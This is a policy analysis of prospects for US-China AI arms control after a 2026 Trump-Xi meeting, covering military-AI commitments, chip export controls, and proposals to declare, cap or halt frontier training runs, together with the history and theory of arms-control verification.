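Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, which reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and that AI should always remain under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's view rather than an agreement, though it does record an agreement to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. It does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

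Trump went further at the White House the next day, joking that super intelligence "may be too super" and announcing that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

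The announcement was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win, though it may be a smaller change than it looks. In remarks connected with the APEC summit, he had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which is compatible with an arrangement between two governments. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he also said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes that, he will probably accept only guardrails that do not restrict the race itself.

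Bessent gave a third account in a CNBC interview, also on 20 November (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

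These commitments differ. Suppose an officer orders an air campaign, and AI-controlled drones then choose the targets. The last version allows this because a human started the operation, but the first prohibits it because no human took part in choosing the targets. Armies are most interested in using AI for decisions that the last version allows and the first prohibits.

If the leaders agreed to the broad version, it goes well beyond Lima, covering armed force in general rather than nuclear weapons alone. The evidence that they did is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. On the day the leaders met, China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. So a lack of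 time or of a suitable document does not easily explain why military AI was left out. Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into something more specific, or Xi may have said more in private than Beijing wanted to publish.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council thinks the missing definitions matter in practice. He told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Unless governments specify which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. A person would still be involved, but might do little more than approve the recommendation. It is doubtful that an outsider could check even that a person had approved it.

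The leaders are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to the Reuters report, they will probably need to decide on tariff cuts and the trade truce there. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Reuters report lists nothing on AI for the summit, although a published text on guardrails or military decisions would settle much of what the Shenzhen meeting left open.

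### Chip restrictions and Pax Silica

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Chinese companies can train models on chips they do not own by renting computing time from data centres in other countries. The rule restricts this remote access. It also increases scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

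Unlike the bilateral commitments, the rule is binding American law, has a named department to administer it, and allows companies that break it to be penalized. But it is unilateral, so the United States can tighten or withdraw it without consulting China, and China has promised nothing in return.

Commerce issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, is also the lead American official on relations with China. The department responsible for cooperating with Beijing on AI was therefore also restricting China's supply of compute.

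Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He added that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that few Chinese orders had arrived because China was building its own chips. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, though he conceded that China would then make its own. Cui Fan, a Beijing economist interviewed by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

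The United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War while still signing arms control treaties with it. But the missile treaties did not limit Soviet computers, which were among the goods the embargo covered. An AI agreement would probably count the same chips that the export controls withhold, and Beijing might conclude that inspections were a way to enforce those controls from inside China. The November rule strengthens the suspicion that Sullivan described, though it does not make an agreement impossible.

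The United States launched the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 with countries including Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. The signatories promise to work together on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers. The State Department leads the work. The declaration is a political commitment with no inspection system, and its members do not promise to limit their own AI.

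Pax Silica is active cooperation within one bloc. China is not a member, and much of the initiative's purpose is to reduce dependence on China. It could help with verification later, because its members make many of the machines and parts that advanced chips require. Between the two leading powers, though, it works more like an alliance than arms control, and adding members would not show that the rivals were any closer to an agreement.

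### The multilateral record

Agreements that include more countries require less of them. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They assess published evidence and write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. They have no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's data, and their mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel could still give governments a common account of what frontier models can do, which would help any later negotiation over what to limit.

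Military AI has its own series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Each has ended with a political statement that governments apply to their own forces and that nobody verifies. The United States and China both endorsed the first statement, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the statement but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but the United States and China did not. This may be partly because the texts had become more detailed. Bessent's account of Shenzhen is more surprising given that neither government would sign a non-binding list of principles on the same subject nine months earlier.

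The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, legally requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and to report to one another on how they do so. But it excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security, so it leaves out most of what an arms control agreement would cover.

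The oldest of these efforts concerns lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed them since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The group's latest mandate was to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether it should be legally binding. The group was to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all others accept. Any elements the group agreed on would not be binding until states had turned them into a protocol and ratified it. The mandate did not require the elements to include verification.

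## What could states agree to disclose, limit or stop?

Neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel requires the United States or China to tell the other about its training runs. Governments that wanted to go further could declare large runs in advance, ban undeclared runs, cap the size of runs, or halt work towards superintelligence. Each step would require more evidence than the one before it, and would usually need more countries to take part.

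| Agreement | Promise | Parties needed | What each side gains | Fact to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance declaration | Notify the other side before a large run | The United States and China | Fewer surprises and false alarms | A declared run matches its description |
| Ban on undeclared runs | Start no large run without declaring it and allowing monitoring | Both, then other states with large data centres | Confidence that silence means no large run | No other large run is taking place |
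| Ceiling on training size | Train nothing above an agreed number of FLOP | Every state able to exceed the ceiling | No need to match a rival's ever larger runs | No run exceeds the ceiling, even in disguised pieces |
| Halt | Stop large training runs and the research that could replace them | Nearly every state | Protection from an AI that nobody can control | No hidden chips, training or research |

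### Declaring large training runs

A government could promise to notify another before any of its companies starts a training run above a certain size. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The agreement didn't limit launches, but it made radar operators less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

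*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. The treaty includes declarations as an early step towards much stricter rules. At this stage, the United States and China would announce major training runs and deployments beforehand. Once a year, each would also tell the other in confidence what its most consequential systems can do, what hardware they use, and where its data centres are. Neither would hand over model weights or algorithms.

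With such declarations, a government would have less need to guess at a rival's plans from satellite photographs. But a rival could leave out anything it wanted to hide, so the absence of a declaration would not show that there was nothing to declare.

### A ban on undeclared runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes a stricter arrangement. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and an undeclared or unmonitored run of that size would be a breach. Both could still build models of any size, but each would get warning of what the other was about to build.

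National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If an operator had 50,000 chips but its records accounted for only 30,000, the secretariat could ask for managed access to find out how the other 20,000 had been used.

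Daley thinks this would appeal to both governments only if both expect AI development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. The burden of an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise must also outweigh the benefits of secrecy. He assumes these conditions hold and does not claim to show that they do.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on them. Let *a* be the chance that a state makes the next big advance, *S* what it gains by surprising its rival, and *W* what it loses if its rival surprises it. Mutual warning removes both kinds of surprise, so the state prefers it when

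(1 − a) × W > a × S

A leader with an 80 per cent chance of making the next advance would agree only if *W* were more than four times *S*, while its rival, with a 20 per cent chance, would agree if *W* were more than a quarter of *S*. When leads are temporary, *S* may be small because a surprise gains the leader little, but *W* is still large because an emergency effort to catch up is expensive. If a lead could become permanent, *S* might be as large as *W*, and the leader would refuse.

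Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead that short makes mutual warning plausible, unless AI systems that improve AI systems can make the lead permanent. Trump's remark in November that "whoever wins SI wins" suggests that he would value *S* highly.

### A ceiling on training size

States have often agreed on numerical limits for weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships, and its parties scrapped dozens of large ones to comply. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. For AI, the obvious quantity to limit is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities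 before training it.

The level of a ceiling on the size of training runs would determine who benefits. If it were above the largest run so far, the leading state would keep its advantage and both sides would avoid competing to build ever larger data centres. If it were well below that, companies in the trailing state could catch up while those in the leading state could not train anything larger. The leader could still use its existing models, so its advantage would shrink gradually.

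A state that is behind may still refuse to negotiate. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk before the September summit, discusses Plan A, a proposal that includes declarations of compute and a pause in AI training by 2029. Like Sullivan, he thinks Beijing may suspect a trap. He also notes that China seems to be building towards nuclear parity with the United States instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and he expects it to treat AI the same way.

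Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the comparison with weapons altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for NIPP, an American security think tank. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, that states compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it, and that arms control was never designed for that kind of competition. This is a serious objection to a ceiling, because a state could comply while stockpiling chips for when the agreement ended. It matters less for declarations, which do not restrict that competition.

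### A halt to work towards superintelligence

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, would be unacceptable. If they are right about the danger, superintelligence threatens every country no matter who builds it, and the leading state gains as much from a halt as its rivals. Governments that doubt the danger would see mainly the drawbacks of a halt. Scher and colleagues list several, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and leaks of sensitive information through inspections.

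The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that, the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the draft's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. It measures groups of chips against the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor.

| Limit in the draft | Level | Rule |
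|---|---|---|
| New training runs | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may exceed it |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may exceed it |
| Monitored training | 10²² FLOP | Runs above it need approval and monitoring |
| Chip clusters | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Owners must keep them in declared facilities |

These are low limits. The trillion-weight model described at the start used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 120 times the ceiling, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. Companies could keep selling access to those models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, but two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory with undeclared chips could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but would struggle to exceed the ceiling.

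A company planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list and would have to report its code, its data and the amount of computation. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips, training spread across many sites, and better training methods for general-purpose models. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

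An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The council would appoint the body's Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall that person at any time.

The draft allows existing models to keep running because Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that those models could not do much to advance superintelligence. They acknowledge that if AI could substantially automate its own development, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training. AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, so the longer governments wait, the less a limit on training alone would achieve.

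### How other states would join

Two governments could start exchanging declarations now, and others could join later using the same forms. A ban on undeclared runs would need more countries fairly soon, because a company could otherwise avoid declaring a run by renting chips in a country outside the agreement. Daley limits his example to the United States and China for simplicity, but says a real arrangement would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services.

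A halt by the United States and China would soon need to include other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Their draft agreement therefore uses access to chips as an incentive to join. Members could normally buy and sell AI chips among themselves, under monitoring, while sales to non-members would be refused by default. Sales of chip-making machines, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval, because a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

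Other countries might resent accepting American and Chinese inspectors without a vote of their own. The council could admit new members, but either founder could block them. Scher and colleagues defend this as a way to make decisions quickly. The agreement would also need to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Taiwan already considers itself bound by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party, and allows international inspections of its nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest it could do the same for chips.

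The paper outlines six stages as one possible path, not a recommendation. The two leaders would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Secure communication channels and the declarations described above would follow. The governments would then negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used, but the full agreement would not take effect until the fourth stage. The last two stages cover research into making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it. The incident channel is a second-stage measure, although the leaders have not announced the first-stage promise about cyberattacks.

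Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Seven were former American officials, and six were involved in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is small and was recruited through one diplomat's contacts, but the former officials had negotiated with China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate.

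### What happens after a breach

If one government failed to declare a run under a purely voluntary arrangement, the other could do little more than complain. Daley wants the parties to his stricter arrangement to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow, but he does not specify the penalties. The most obvious penalty is for the injured side to stop declaring its own runs, but then neither side would have warning of the other's runs. A better penalty, perhaps extra inspections, would hurt the offender while keeping the declarations going.

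Under the Scher draft, a government accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Those deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but at the speeds assumed in the draft, 100,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in under three hours and could complete the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about two weeks. The dispute procedure would often begin after a forbidden run had finished, so inspectors could stop a run only if they were already monitoring the chips.

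A member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so with only two members, either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it was in breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

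If the council were deadlocked, the remaining remedy would be force. The draft allows members to take "Protective Actions" against anyone, including non-members, if they have credible evidence that the target is building superintelligence. These actions could include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The state that acted would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and other members would promise not to retaliate. This is close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but with rules. The rules might make an attack easier to interpret, but it is hard to believe that China or the United States would keep a promise not to retaliate after the other had bombed its data centres.

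Finke assumes a milder arrangement, in which a state that broke a ceiling would mainly damage its reputation. That might deter a government that depended on trade with the other parties, but it would hardly deter one that expected a decisive advantage from cheating.

### When training becomes more efficient

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP required for a given capability fall to a third each year. If that continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after *n* years produce a model that once needed

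10²⁴ × 3ⁿ FLOP

After four years, a model trained at the ceiling would be as capable as one trained with 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, and a few months later such a model would match the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP example. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds every year. In just over four years, it would fall to 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in a week.

Sudden advances are harder to plan for. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on research largely for this reason. Without such restrictions, monitoring would eventually have to extend to ordinary consumer computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

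If training became more efficient, the parties could adjust a declaration requirement more easily than a ceiling. Lowering the size at which companies had to declare a run would make more of them report and reveal something about their work, but nobody would have to stop. Lowering the ceiling would forbid runs that were legal the year before.

Under the Scher draft, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The authors think that requiring consensus protects the agreement against pressure to relax its limits. Consensus would make the FLOP limit harder to raise, but if researchers kept finding better methods, a fixed limit would allow more capable models each year, so a government that wanted looser limits would only have to veto any reduction.

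### Stating a purpose and ending an agreement

Finke examined how earlier treaties end, including nuclear arms treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None sets out conditions for the treaty to lapse once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave. Several allow withdrawal when "extraordinary events" have endangered a country's supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and North Korea invoked another to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawal that many states still do not recognise.

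Finke argues that the parties to an AI treaty would need to agree on why they were limiting training as well as on the limit itself. A government worried about engineered pandemics might raise the limit once developers could reliably stop people from misusing their models. A government worried about losing control of the models would still want to wait. If the treaty did not state its purpose, the two could accept the same limit and then disagree about when to lift it.

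Finke compares several tests for deciding when to raise the ceiling. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it does not show whether AI has become safer, and companies could spend the months before it preparing to expand. An absence of AI incidents is weak evidence of safety, since it does not show what would happen without the ceiling, and someone who wanted to keep the ceiling could stage an incident. A council of experts could judge progress in safety more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict.

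Finke therefore recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling on computation. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or end the agreement. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before they had agreed on specific cuts. Because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, Finke would apply the ceiling from the beginning. But if efficiency kept tripling every year, a ceiling left unchanged for five years would end up allowing models that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start.

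Deadlock would end the limits under Finke's proposal but preserve them under the Scher draft. Under Finke's, a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse both the conditions and an extension, and the limits would lapse. The Scher draft has no end date, so a government that wanted to keep the limits could veto their removal. The draft suggests lifting them only after alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, has succeeded for years and experts agree that its methods work.

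The proposals also differ on how quickly a state could leave. Finke recommends four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to match the members. Members would need to be free to respond before that country's data centre was ready, and he notes that a company has built a frontier data centre in about four months. But four months is only slightly longer than the three-month training run in the opening example, so the remaining members would have little time to react if a member left to race.

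The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. The state would also remain subject to Protective Actions after it left. A government that left because it believed its survival was at stake would be unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They mention a stronger option that they left out of the draft, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Each country would then have to trust its rival not to use the switches in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

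## Why do states so rarely accept inspection, and should they accept it here?

A ban on undeclared runs, a ceiling on training or a halt would require governments to let foreigners check what their AI companies are doing. States have rarely allowed such checks on their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling, because rivals could in principle agree on the balance of power that an arms race would produce and save the expense of racing. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016.

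Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspection because an inspector who can tell whether a base holds banned weapons can often also tell how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could end its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

In their model, state B could arm in secret and state A wants to stop it. A rewards B for staying unarmed and withdraws the reward if it finds out that B has cheated. Let *s* be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *d* the chance that A detects one that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the largest reward A can afford, *G* is what B gains from success, and *k* is the cost of the programme. Leaving aside a discount for later payoffs, B complies if

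[s + d(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − k

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose, since A learns of a programme when A detects it or when it succeeds. The right side is what B can expect to gain. If *s* is 0.2, *R* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1, then *d* must be at least 0.625, so A needs roughly a 63 per cent chance of catching B in time.

Suppose state A will accept an arms agreement with state B only if it has a good enough chance of detecting cheating. If A's satellites and spies provide that chance, the two states need no inspectors. Otherwise B has to let inspectors in, and what they learn would also help A in a war. Beyond some level of access, A would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement, so B won't allow that much access. If B can safely allow only enough access for a 50 per cent chance of detection, and A needs a higher chance, no level of inspection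 satisfies both states and they go on arming. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

A smaller temptation to cheat makes agreement easier. If *G* were 30, a 38 per cent chance of detection would be enough. Coe and Vaynman give the example that a treaty allowing a state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, because a few hidden bombs matter less. Similarly, a hidden training run would matter less if both sides were still building large models than if everyone else had halted. A halt therefore needs more intrusive inspection than a ban on undeclared runs.

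In the model, if inspectors could learn whether B was complying and nothing else, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this. The inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, whose job included concealing the programmes. But Saddam also lived in the palaces, and the office protected him from assassination. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons. They could make the same mistake about China if it kept inspectors out of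 a data centre that also served its army or police.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through years of construction, but limits on aircraft or armies would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run so low that its safety depended on keeping the shortage secret.

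In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own facilities. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 relied on narrower methods. At a Soviet factory in Votkinsk, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah.

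These cases show that governments worried about the trade-off, often in confidential papers, but not that they would have reached agreement without it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that adversaries must first want a deal. Coe and Vaynman think Washington and Baghdad could have avoided war if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam, but that assumes Washington would have settled for disarming Saddam when it was trying to remove him.

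### Missiles, biology and data centres

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions look alike. A close look reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used, because the same equipment serves other weapons, sits near them or contains valuable commercial designs.

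They classified 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements faced few technical obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements worked with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including modern biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements. |

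Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they were easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and warheads, so the United States wanted inspectors at both space and missile facilities before it would freeze missile numbers. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet military had put its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. Washington dropped its demand for inspections, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed.

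Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this success. Vaynman and Volpe say the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that distinguished them by their design and launch facilities. Both explanations could be true. For AI, the first suggests that governments should invest in better sensors, and the second that they could also make their data centres easier to inspect, for example by keeping military work in separate buildings.

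Biology is much harder to inspect. Daley notes in War on the Rocks that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the building around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in Vaynman and Volpe's hardest category, and it has no inspectorate.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in that category too, because its purpose would be hidden in its software. This forecast extends their theory well beyond the cases they tested. They deliberately left out both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. Their forecast also concerns military AI systems, not the data centres that train general-purpose models.

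Daley places data centres between missiles and biology as targets for inspection. Large ones are hard to hide, but the same chips may serve customers, spies and soldiers. A rival could learn from records of the chips' use how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how often a laboratory runs experiments. The rival could also keep the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

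Distinguishability may matter less for AI than Vaynman and Volpe suggest. If a rule covers every large training run, civilian or military, a monitor does not need to know what the model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles so that inspectors would not have to tell civilian trucks from army transport. That ban would have been enormously costly to the civilian economy. A low ceiling on training would also be expensive, but a duty to declare large runs would cost much less. Under either rule, integration would remain a problem because the monitored data centres would still hold other secrets.

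Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could instead agree to limit how they use AI without restricting its development. A ban on attacking hospitals with AI, for instance, would need no inspectors inside data centres. But a victim could respond only after the damage was done.

### Three inspections or seven

In the nuclear test talks of 1962 and 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over how much doubt about compliance to accept. An earlier informal pause in testing, without inspectors, had lasted nearly three years until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). Distant instruments could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted the right to visit some of the suspicious sites.

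In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), the American negotiator Arthur Dean explains how the Americans arrived at their numbers. He had asked for one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists claimed their country had no more than 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100, which gave 20. In November 1962, Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that better instruments would let Washington accept a number nearer eight to ten. Kuznetsov offered two or three. When Dean asked for scientific evidence for the Soviet position, Kuznetsov said that this would only prolong the discussion.

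Moscow believed Dean had hinted at between two and four inspections. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) denied this and said he had hoped for a matching Soviet concession. Khrushchev replied that inspection was unnecessary in general and that he was offering two or three visits only for the sake of an agreement. By early 1963, Washington was asking for seven inspections a year and Moscow was offering three.

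Suppose a state hides one test among its unidentified events. If inspectors pick events at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site, their chance of finding the hidden test is the number of inspections divided by the number of events.

| Inspections a year | 60 unidentified events | 100 unidentified events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 3% |
| 7 | 12% | 7% |
| 12 | 20% | 12% |
| 20 | 33% | 20% |

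In practice the inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events, so their chances of catching a test would have been higher. A state would also probably have needed several tests to develop a weapon. If it hid three among 60 events, seven random inspections would have had a 32 per cent chance of catching at least one, compared with 14 per cent for three inspections.

Daley calls both numbers political judgments, although by Dean's account the American figures began with a formula. That formula still included a judgment, since no scientific finding required one inspection for every five events. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

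Dean said that two or three inspections would be too few in practice, because the United States would always want to keep one in reserve and so would effectively have only one to use. The Soviets worried about spying. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security precautions during the inspectors' journeys, but admitted that he did not fully understand why inspections were so difficult for Khrushchev. Another obstacle, according to the former American diplomat James Goodby, was Moscow's belief that the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing.

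The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the United States and the Soviet Union could each monitor without inspectors on the other's territory. Underground testing continued. An AI agreement could similarly limit large data centres that satellites can see but set no rules about what happens inside them.

### The record of inspection

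The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the most extensive inspection system, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the agency compares what a state declares with what inspectors measure and with outside evidence such as trade data and news reports. Each facility lists its nuclear material by type, quantity and location, and the agency checks whether the amounts add up.

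States tolerate inspections of nuclear plants partly because the plants are isolated from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that the officials worried about exposing other military secrets. The officials also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

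Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. She judged a public database of news, patents and chip shipments highly feasible because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. She rated the feasibility of a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as low because no international body has the power to demand it. But the inventory would be far more useful than the database for checking a limit on compute.

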